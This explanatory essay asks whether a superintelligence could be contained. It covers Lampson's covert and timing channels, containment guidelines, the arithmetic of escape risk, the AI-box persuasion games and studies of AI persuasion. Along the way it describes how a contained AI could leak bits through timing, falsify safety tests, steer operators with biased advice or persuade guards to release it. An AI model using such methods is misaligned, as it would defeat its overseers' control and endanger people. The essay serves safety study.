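# Can a superintelligence be contained, and would one that escaped be an unlimited threat?

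## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI, have long asked whether people could contain an AI far more capable than themselves, and what would happen if they failed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such a machine in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about its dangers, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. One extreme answer is that no containment would work, and that an escaped AI would grow in ability and reach until it threatened everything that exists. This answer combines several claims, some of which have much more support than others.

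### Four terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adopts Good's definition of a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A single system that outperformed the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best managers at running companies would be a candidate.

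In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers a lower bound for superintelligence of a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week, but they could not run two hundred years of experiments in that time, and MIRI concedes that testing would slow them down.

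Some philosophers doubt that the idea of superintelligence is coherent, since intelligence may be a bundle of skills with no single scale on which one mind could rank far above another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe this doubt in *AI Survival Stories* (2026) and give Bostrom's reply that a mind thinking just as a human does, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent whatever intelligence turns out to be.

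Containment, also called boxing or confinement, means keeping a running AI from affecting or informing the outside world except by permitted means. For example, a program might run on a computer in a locked room with no network connection, while one operator types questions and reads the answers off a screen. Here the screen is the permitted means, so containment holds as long as what happens inside the machine affects the world outside the room only through the screen.

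An escape is any effect a contained system has on the outside world that its operators did not permit. The program would escape if it copied itself to a computer down the hall. It would also escape if it talked the operator into breaking the rules and carrying a file home, even though the lock held and the computer had no network connection.

A bounded domain is a restricted set of things that a system can observe and do. In chess, Stockfish takes in a position and outputs a legal move, and no sequence of legal moves transfers money or opens a door. A rich domain is the opposite. It has too many options for humans to survey, and nobody can put a firm limit on what a good enough player might achieve there. Much of the alarm about superintelligence comes from picturing chess-like dominance in a rich domain. Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, asks people to imagine the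 world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make the better moves, and MIRI builds on the comparison. But total superiority at chess has given chess programs no power over anything else, so the danger Russell describes depends on the move from a bounded domain to a rich one.

MIRI uses words like "want" and "seek" to mean only that a system keeps adjusting its actions to bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess engine Stockfish already does this within its game.

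### Five premises

Laid out in steps, the strong answer is this:

1. Nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence that is in useful contact with the world.
2. Once out, it would rapidly improve itself.
3. It would seek resources, with no point at which it had enough.
4. Nobody on Earth could stop it.
5. Nothing in physics would stop its spread short of everything that exists.

The claim includes the words "useful contact" because it would be false without them. MIRI grants that people could make an AI harmless by burying it deep underground, with no network connection and no human contact. Nobody would pay to build an AI that would be kept that way.

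Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of a catastrophe is not evidence for the whole pathway, and this applies to each step in the list above. A system that escapes onto the internet won't necessarily become more capable, because that depends on chips, electricity and how long experiments take. Even if it improves enormously, it might want something it can finish, such as making exactly one million paperclips, after which it would have no use for more steel. A system with no such stopping point might still be defeated because people noticed in time or other AIs stood in its way. And one that defeated every opponent on Earth would still be limited by the speed of light.

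The events the premises describe also don't have to happen in order. A company may release its system, in which case it doesn't matter how secure the box is. MIRI thinks this is more likely, because developers want AI to have a large effect on the world and give it the access it needs for that.

A catastrophe for humanity doesn't require every premise on the list. It requires that a system be at large, whether it escaped or was released, that it pursue something that uses up what people need to live, and that nobody be able to stop it in time. Its goal need not be unlimited, because a system that consumed the Earth and then stopped would be enough. Rapid self-improvement would make matters worse, but a system might already be strong enough on the day it got out. The fifth premise isn't needed either, since one of MIRI's scenarios takes place entirely on Earth. In it, self-replicating machinery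 gives off so much heat and waste that the planet becomes uninhabitable within a few months.

As an invented example, if each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. Without the premises about self-improvement and cosmic spread, the chance that the other three are true is about 51 per cent. A reader can therefore reject those two premises and still have most of the reason for worry.

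Cappelen and his co-authors estimate the risk by considering how humanity could survive. They list four ways, any one of which would be enough: science never produces extremely powerful AI, the world bans it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human life, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Someone who gives each an even chance of working if the earlier ones fail should still put the chance of destruction at one in sixteen. Cappelen and his co-authors therefore think that dismissing the risk takes unreasonable confidence.

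The third and fourth premises do not guarantee extinction either, even together. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) grants that the system is acquisitive and has no regard for human interests, but still finds reasons for it to show restraint. If humans can flee to a rival system, competition limits how much each system takes. If a single system rules everyone, it gains more by taking from human output every year than by destroying the people who produce it. If the system has no long-term stake, it can still gain more from trade than from theft, because humans can withhold what they have yet to produce. People fare worse in each case than in the one before. All three cases depend on human work remaining valuable to the system. MIRI denies that it would, arguing that people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars. This assumption seems to me the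 weak point in Thompson's case, at least over the long run.

Some routes to disaster would remain even if all five premises were refuted. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with slow damage to economic and political structures, which builds up until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intends it, which may be a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Cappelen and his co-authors add a future in which millions of AIs with only human-level ability run large parts of the economy and the weapons systems.

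### Who holds what

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the best-known defenders of the first four premises. Both reviewed *The Problem*, which puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy focuses on control. He compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a bug. Defenders of this position can also cite a theorem that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will do harm.

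Others expect powerful AI to stay controllable. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually and countermeasures will keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. He also expects people to have their own AI assistants to filter out manipulation by hostile ones. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, records two blunter versions of this view. The science writer Brian Clegg asks why nobody could pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expects engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they dislike.

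Other critics object to the attention that worst cases receive. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie worry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a related argument: AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, and there are good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway, so scenarios of takeover by a superintelligence need few resources of their own. The last step is the doubtful one, because a general remedy may not be enough for a particular danger. The argument concerns where to spend effort, so someone could accept it and still believe all five premises.

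The dispute over the premises is mostly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from hundreds of podcast interviews, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, about 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and 11 per cent concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually capability will arrive and whether the world could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are not a random sample of experts, but the result gives some hope that evidence can help settle the dispute.

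### What "omniversal" could mean

People sometimes call the threat in the fifth premise "omniversal", a word that comes mainly from fiction. A Marvel Comics handbook defines the omniverse as the collection of every universe and dimension, including the real world and every possible fictional one. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling devices, uses "omniversal" to describe the scale of an annihilation. AI researchers have no settled use for the word, and their own terms describe what happens to people. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

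Applied to AI, the word could mean at least three things. The smallest is a threat to the Earth, including its people and other life. A larger one is a threat to the reachable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach at up to the speed of light. This would include a threat to any life elsewhere in that region and to everything humanity's descendants might have done there. The largest is a threat to all universes, if others exist, and only this meaning fits the word "omniversal".

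An "unlimited" threat could mean a threat to the Earth, to the reachable universe, or to other universes, and each claim needs different evidence. A threat to the Earth depends on what machines and governments can do, while a threat to the reachable universe depends on facts about spacecraft and cosmology. A threat to other universes would require some way for events here to affect them, and evidence about computer security can't show whether one exists. Nearly all the outcomes that AI researchers argue over are threats to the Earth, which are already as bad as anything could be for the people living on it.

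### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom compares the developer of an AI to an employer, who needs an employee to carry out the employer's wishes even though the employee has their own. Watching how the AI behaves is not enough to tell whether its aims are good, since a clever system with bad aims has reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. Bostrom therefore divides the remaining methods into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

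Capability control includes boxing, which is containment as defined above. Boxing is difficult because a useful system has to interact with somebody. Developers could also limit the system's computing power or information, but Bostrom doubts that they could easily find a level that makes it weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be worth having. A powerful mind may also work out a lot from very little information. Tripwires are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some line, sometimes using bait that only a dangerous system would take. Incentive methods give the system reasons to cooperate. For example, a developer might build it to care so little about the distant future that a long plot is never worth the risk of detection. Incentive methods fit only loosely under capability control, because they influence what the system chooses to do and leave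 its abilities unchanged.

Motivation selection is the attempt to build a system that would not misuse its abilities even if nothing confined it. If it worked, flaws in containment would matter much less, and the premise about endless resource-seeking would no longer hold. MIRI objects that nobody knows how to do it. Developers train neural networks by rewarding behaviour they can observe, and a system can learn to give the approved answers without acquiring the aims its developers intended.

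The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary on Bostrom for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that developers would have to put methods from either family in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too strong for anyone to constrain. The reading-group guide adds that boxes, stunting and tripwires may only help until someone less careful builds an AI without them. The guide also notes that this could be too pessimistic, since a well-controlled system might itself help bring about a more stable situation. Boxing predates Bostrom's book by four decades, as the computer scientist Butler Lampson published rules for confining an untrusted program in 1973.

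## What it takes to isolate a program

In the 1970s the worry was privacy. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who wants to run somebody else's program, such as an income tax calculator, on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from opening files it doesn't need, but it has to read the income figures, and it could pass them on to its author. Unlike a wrong tax calculation, a leak usually leaves no evidence, so the customer may never find out.

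The confinement problem is to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the customer. The method has to work for every program, because the customer can't see what is inside the one being run. Lampson promises that no confined program will leak information, but some may no longer do their job.

### Three kinds of channel

Lampson sorts the ways the figures could get out into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read later, such as a file in the author's folder. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, which can carry more information than it should. Lampson's example is the bill. The author has to see what the customer owes, and the program could choose the last digits of the amount to encode something about the customer.

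A covert channel is one that nobody meant to carry information at all. When one program works harder, the others on the same machine slow down, so the author could run one of those others and watch its speed. In the university slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov uses "timing channel" for a channel that carries information through when something happens rather than what happens.

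The slowdown may be tiny, and other activity on the machine may hide most of it. Lampson points out that this only slows the leak, because codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero. If the program's author reads each signal correctly only 51 times in 100, the program can repeat the signal about 13,500 times. By going with the majority of those readings, the author will be right about 99 per cent of the time.

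A program has a channel to the outside wherever its behavior makes a measurable difference there. If it can do either of two things, and an observer outside can tell which it did even slightly better than by guessing, then one can stand for yes and the other for no, whether or not the designers intended it. Every running computer takes time, draws power and gives off heat, and all of these can vary with what it is computing.

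Lampson's leaky program has an accomplice outside who knows the code and is watching for it, which a contained AI may lack. A pattern in the electricity use has no effect if nobody looks for it. The AI might find a receiver in another AI, or in an engineer who studies the power readings for other reasons, but it can't count on one. Covert channels are therefore probably a smaller part of the AI problem than they were of Lampson's. The permitted channel is a larger part, since somebody is always reading it.

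### Lampson's rules

Lampson first requires that the program have no memory from one run to the next. Otherwise it could store the data and give it to its author the next time he ran the program. An AI that keeps notes between sessions fails this condition.

The simplest rule after that is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson accepts that this would work but calls it impractical, since a program can hardly do anything without help from the operating system. The looser transitivity rule lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. The customer has to trust the operating system, because it enforces the confinement and is not itself confined.

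The last two rules, masking and enforcement, cover the remaining channels. Under masking, the customer decides what the program puts into every legitimate and covert channel. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, so the program can't affect the amount. Under enforcement, the operating system makes the program comply with the customer's decisions. It might slow the program down to a set speed, or add pointless disk activity to hide the real activity.

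These rules depend on a complete list of channels, and Lampson doubts that there is a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contains every kind he could think of, which was reasonable for a short note about software such as tax programs. But a superintelligence might think of others, so the list is a poor guarantee against one unless a proof about the enclosure could rule out any further channels.

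Enforcement can also take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting how much information each channel can carry instead.

### Counting the bits

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the operators let a contained AI answer twenty such questions and do nothing else. Each answer doubles the number of possible sequences, giving 2^20, or 1,048,576. That is enough for the AI to pick out any message in a codebook of about a million, using only 20 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three typed characters.

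Now suppose the AI also chooses when to reply, and someone outside can distinguish 16 time slots. Each reply can then take 2 × 16 = 32 forms, so it carries 5 bits instead of 1. Twenty replies carry 100 bits, enough to pick out one of 2^100 (about 10^30) possible messages. A transcript of the answers would show only 20 of those bits, because the other 80 are in the timing.

Masking and enforcement remove the 80 bits carried by timing. The enclosure holds each reply and releases it exactly one minute after the question, whatever the AI does, so the total drops back to 20 bits. But if the AI can miss the deadline, silence becomes a third possible reply, and twenty replies can together carry nearly 32 bits. The enclosure can prevent this by printing "no" whenever it has no answer to release.

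Limiting an AI's output in each session doesn't limit its total output. At one bit each, twenty answers a day add up to 7,300 bits in a year, enough for about 900 typed characters, although an AI with no memory would have trouble continuing a message from the day before.

The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how much harm it can do. If the operators have promised to build any machine the AI approves of, one bit is enough to get a dangerous machine built.

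### Is a leakproof system useless?

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest kind of containment, which he called a "leakproof singularity". A singularity is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. People would create advanced AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, study it there, and decide whether it was safe to release.

Chalmers concluded that isolating an AI completely was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that has no effect on us is no use to us. We would at least have to look at it, and as soon as we do, information passes from the simulated world into ours.

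The people watching an AI could presumably let it out, and Chalmers argued that if it knew enough about them, it could persuade them to, through what it said or just how it behaved. People would therefore also have to keep information from getting in, which rules out conversation and human books. Even then, the AI might learn something about its makers from how they had designed its world. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages because he considered them safer than giving an AI a physical body.

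Chalmers is right that observing an AI lets information out, and Lampson had already made much the same point about any effect, however small. But the leak may be too small to matter. For example, a person who reads a single "yes" from the AI has received information, but one bit is too little to carry a persuasive speech.

How much a superintelligence could do with very little is an open question, and people also disagree about how much information it would need to understand the world. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) cites two guesses. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount of data. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation.

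In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) responds to Chalmers with a protocol to limit the leaks. He claims only that it might delay the harm while people continue to benefit from the system. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, applies Lampson's four rules to AI, with a text terminal as the legitimate channel and the hum of a cooling fan as a possible covert one. Yampolskiy's proposals, as Babcock and colleagues summarise them, include ranking forms of contact by how much information they let through. At the strict end, the AI gives a small number of yes-or-no answers, which the enclosure securely shuffles before releasing.

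In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers praises Yampolskiy's analysis but objects to one recommendation, that nobody should ever release the AI even with good reason to think it benign. He argues that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first were benign. He and Yampolskiy agree that no enclosure will hold a superintelligence indefinitely. Yampolskiy's reply establishes that a leaky system can still be useful for a while, though it becomes less useful as the limits on what it may send get tighter.

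### What a usable container requires

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy treat this loss of usefulness as an engineering problem. They propose confining an advanced AI temporarily, so that it can be tested while researchers work on giving it aims that would make confinement unnecessary.

A container used to test an AI's safety also has to protect the tests, the monitoring and the hardware from the AI. Unplugging the network cable may keep the AI off the internet, but it doesn't stop the AI from tampering with these. An AI that could falsify a safety test might not need to break out, because its developers would release it.

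Babcock and his co-authors also want a container that holds even if one part turns out to have a flaw. They found that every major product for running untrusted software in isolation had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. They therefore ask for several layers that work in different ways, and for tripwires that warn people when the AI has broken through a layer. The tripwires belong in the outer layers, where the AI can't easily study them or switch them off.

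If each of three layers has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. The failures would not be independent if a single bug in shared hardware could defeat all three layers, or if one administrator held every password, so the layers should be built differently. Babcock and colleagues also want independent experts to spend a long time reviewing the design, because anyone can design a system that they themselves can't break.

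The container has to be convenient too. If it doesn't work with the tools researchers use, sooner or later one of them will disable a safeguard to get something done. The guidelines sort containment into three levels according to how much it burdens the people who work with it.

| Level | Cost to the researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Low enough that people will use it without much persuasion | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines |
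| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Real-time supervision from outside; stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | High enough to put a developer behind its competitors | A few yes-or-no answers; computing on data that stays encrypted throughout; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Only heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence, and Babcock and colleagues think light containment is unlikely to be enough for one. They also expect developers in a race to reject heavy containment, because rivals who went without it would get ahead. If they are right, these developers will tend to choose the measures least likely to work. Because competition causes this, a rule that bound every developer could change it. Light containment is still useful to teams that don't think they are close to human-level AI, since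 it might hold a system long enough for them to notice that they were wrong.

*When AI goes rogue* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) and *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) report that AI agents got out of test environments at leading companies in 2026. None of these agents was a superintelligence. The incidents show that enclosures in everyday use can fail against weaker systems, but they leave open whether heavy containment would fail against a superintelligence.

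### Does containment have to last forever?

Yampolskiy argues against relying on any enclosure mostly because it would have to work indefinitely. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that every security system eventually fails. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he contrasts superintelligence with ordinary computer security. Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and carry on, but a disaster that kills everyone allows no second attempt.

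Small risks add up. If the chance of an escape is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent. To keep the risk over the century to 1 per cent, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 10,000.

The figure of 63 per cent is right only if the chance is the same every year and each year is independent of the others. If engineers keep repairing flaws, so that the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the total stays below 10 per cent however long the enclosure runs. So a system can have some risk of failure every year and still probably never fail. But if the AI inside improves faster than the enclosure, and the yearly chance grows by 3 per cent a year (from 1 per cent to 1.03 per cent in the second year), the total over a century is above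 99 per cent. Yampolskiy expects something more like this, since he thinks defenders can keep up for a while and then the gap in ability becomes too large.

The long-term risk of escape also depends on whether the risks in different years are independent. Suppose an enclosure has an even chance of being perfectly sound, and that if it isn't, the AI has a 2 per cent chance of escaping each year. The chance of an escape in the first year is 1 per cent. Over a century it is about 43 per cent, compared with about 63 per cent if the risk were an independent 1 per cent every year, because each year without an escape makes it more likely that the enclosure is sound. Such years are weaker evidence when the AI is a superintelligence, since it might have already found a flaw and be waiting for a better moment to use it.

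Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that AI can at best be made safer, never 100 per cent safe, and that this is not enough when human existence is at stake. But people already live with other nonzero risks of extinction, so the useful question is how low the total risk can go. Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky applies this kind of standard to keeping an AI's goals stable, rather than to keeping it in a box. Yudkowsky writes that proving the task impossible would require showing that the cumulative chance of failure can't be kept low over many rounds of self-modification. The arithmetic of yearly risks doesn't prove that an enclosure's cumulative chance of failure can't be kept low.

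A single enclosure may not need to last a century. Yampolskiy asks only that it gain time, and the notes to a 2026 interview, The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, give the same view. If the risk of escape is 1 per cent a year, a two-year test carries a risk of about 2 per cent, and the developers can switch the system off when the test ends. But other developers will run their own tests. Fifty laboratories that each run one such test accumulate a hundred years of exposure, and if their risks are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is again 63 per cent.

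## The people who operate the system

Even an enclosure with no technical flaws has people who can open it. An AI that can persuade one of them to do so doesn't need to break the hardware or find a covert channel. Chalmers thought a superintelligence could escape this way. The modest version of the claim is that a capable system could sometimes persuade some operators, and a much bolder version is that it could persuade any operator of anything.

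### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 some people proposed keeping an advanced AI confined until it had convinced its makers that it was friendly. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could talk its makers into releasing it, however firmly they had decided not to. The proposers couldn't imagine anything it might say that would work, so he offered to play the AI himself.

One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They talk by typed chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including stubbornness or breaking character. The AI player can promise or threaten anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats. If the gatekeeper tests one of the AI's inventions, the AI player decides the result. An AI player who fails to get out pays the gatekeeper a small sum. The stake was $10 in the first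 game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July. Yudkowsky wrote these rules after the second game, though he says he had already followed the ones for the AI player.

Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that anyone who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them. On a mailing list that year, he said the purpose was to show that people are wrong when they say nothing could convince them.

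Eliezer Yudkowsky won his first two games as an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more. He won the third game, lost the fourth and fifth, and stopped. The gatekeeper from the third game later said that the money hadn't mattered, and still supports confining AIs as a precaution.

Other people have tried the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous user of the discussion site LessWrong, has won two games as the AI and lost three. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes his first win as the AI, which came in his second game, and a win as the gatekeeper. He then lost two games as the AI to gatekeepers who each paid $300 to play. Before playing, they put his chances at 2 per cent and at less than 1 per cent. Afterwards, they thought he would beat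 an average person 80 or 90 per cent of the time. One of them concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether you can be persuaded.

*AI Boxing (Containment)*, a LessWrong reference page, records 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. Many, but not all, of them released him. The AI player also won in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, where the two players lived together and had no money at stake, and in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, from 2015. The AI player lost in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. The AI player won seven of these fourteen games, which exclude Corwin's.

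These games show that one human can sometimes use text alone to persuade another to do something they had firmly decided against, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His five opponents were far from a random sample, since they were interested enough in AI to ask for a game. Even with a random sample, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

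The secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky says he used no special trick, but outsiders can't rule out that the gatekeepers had motives a real guard would lack, such as wanting the public to take AI risk more seriously. His two losses came when the gatekeepers had more money at stake, which may mean that real consequences make people harder to persuade, though two games are too few to establish that. A real AI might also be able to offer real rewards, which the rules of the game forbid.

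### What experiments have measured

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion directly, by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation with a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with about 77,000 participants. Extra training after a model was built raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Making the models larger or tailoring their messages to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

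In 2025 it was still unclear whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies disagreed, and that differences in context explained much of the disagreement. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had found signs, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that GPT-4 could match or beat ordinary people recruited online. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported an advantage even over people with a financial reason to succeed, though neither study tested AI against expert persuaders.

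Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and human experts persuade people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, and the shifts below are measured against that group.

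| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of competition | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
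| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the 275 tournament winners, debaters and ordinary recruits had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI was also better at persuading people to donate small sums. Participants in another experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

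Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey. The shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The operators of a contained AI control its output, so they could impose the same limits. The AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and a superintelligence might be far more persuasive in fifty words than the models in this experiment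 were.

### From changed opinions to an opened door

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale falls well short of control over a person. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. That is a striking result for 15 minutes of text conversation, but about half still didn't support it. These people also had little reason to resist. Changing their minds about a policy broke no rule and carried no risk to them or anyone else, whereas a guard has instructions and may believe that a mistake would be catastrophic.

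The effect fades, but a guard who releases the system and regrets it a month later may be unable to get it back. Fading would help if the rules required a delay between deciding to release the system and doing it. The AI-box game can't test this, because a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is just told that a week has passed.

The largest uncertainty is how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be than today's models. Those models may already be near a ceiling on persuasion, since people are busy, suspicious and attached to their views, or they may be far below it. Nobody has an experiment that could settle this in advance. The measured results make it reasonable to expect a superintelligence to be more persuasive by text than any human, but they don't show how often it would persuade a prepared guard.

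The claim that a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything is probably false if taken literally. A guard who types "no" without reading the screen will never release the AI, however clever it is, but a permanent lock would work as well. Developers put a person in charge because they hope to release the system if it turns out to be safe, so the guard has to accept some evidence of safety as sufficient. A deceptive AI can aim to produce that evidence. It is therefore more plausible that a superintelligence could mislead a guard who is there to exercise judgement.

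### More guards

Developers could require several operators to agree before releasing an AI, train them to recognise manipulation, and keep some of them from talking to the system. Yudkowsky's rules for his AI-box experiment exclude all of these safeguards and allow only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends. He left versions with a committee for others to try.

Suppose an AI has an even chance of persuading each of five operators, who decide independently. If any one of them can release it alone, it will get out 31 times in 32. If all five have to agree, it will get out only once in 32. Adding people therefore makes an enclosure much weaker or much stronger, depending on whether each of them can act alone.

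Independent judgments are hard to arrange. Five engineers with the same training may all accept the same false demonstration of safety, in which case requiring five signatures is little safer than requiring one. The AI may also get more than one try. If each attempt has a one in 32 chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Operators can reduce this risk by switching the system off after any attempt at persuasion, as long as they notice the attempt.

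There is little evidence on how well training would work. One of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage said he would quite possibly have given in if he hadn't read about the earlier games. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Knowing that the speaker is an AI may not help, since labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive in earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. This evidence concerns persuaders much weaker than a superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think several trained operators would be as easy to persuade as one untrained volunteer.

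### Advice is also influence

Controls on release don't cover what operators do with the AI's answers. Operators run the system to use its advice, and acting on that advice changes the world even if the AI stays contained. If an engineer builds a machine from the AI's design, the AI has affected everything the machine touches. Yudkowsky's game also leaves this out, since a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous device has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape.

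A system can also get advice past its operators more easily than a request for freedom, because releasing it would break an explicit rule, while following a useful suggestion is part of their job. Harm done this way need not involve an escape, since the answer left through the permitted channel and the operators chose to act on it. Requiring five signatures for a release does not prevent such harm if one programmer can copy code the AI wrote into a working product.

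A contained AI could also steer its operators with accurate advice. Suppose a laboratory asks it which of ten research projects to fund. It could give accurate reasons for its choice and still favour the project that would lead to more computing power for itself. A slight bias of this kind would be hard to see in any one recommendation but could add up over several hundred. Some researchers hope to prevent this by designing question-answering systems with no motive to steer their users.

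People are poor at catching false advice by how it sounds. Participants in the 2026 experiments were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. But participants had only minutes to judge what they read, while operators could take months, ask outside specialists, or test a design on a small scale before building it.

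Checking a superintelligence's advice before acting on it protects operators more for some kinds of advice than others. Engineers can check the calculations for a bridge without trusting whoever made them, but the only full test of a twenty-year plan for an economy would be to follow it. Operators could refuse to act on anything they can't check, but they would then give up much of the advice that made a superintelligence worth building.

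## Domains small enough for humans to survey

In some domains, operators can check everything an AI might do. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses has at most nine squares to choose from, and a computer can list all 255,168 possible games in under a second. If all of an AI's possible actions were this limited, its operators wouldn't have to guess what it might think of.

### Options nobody has thought of

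By Yudkowsky's test, a domain is rich if people can't search through all the best strategies and what they know about how the domain works doesn't let them easily rule out that an agent could cause a given event.

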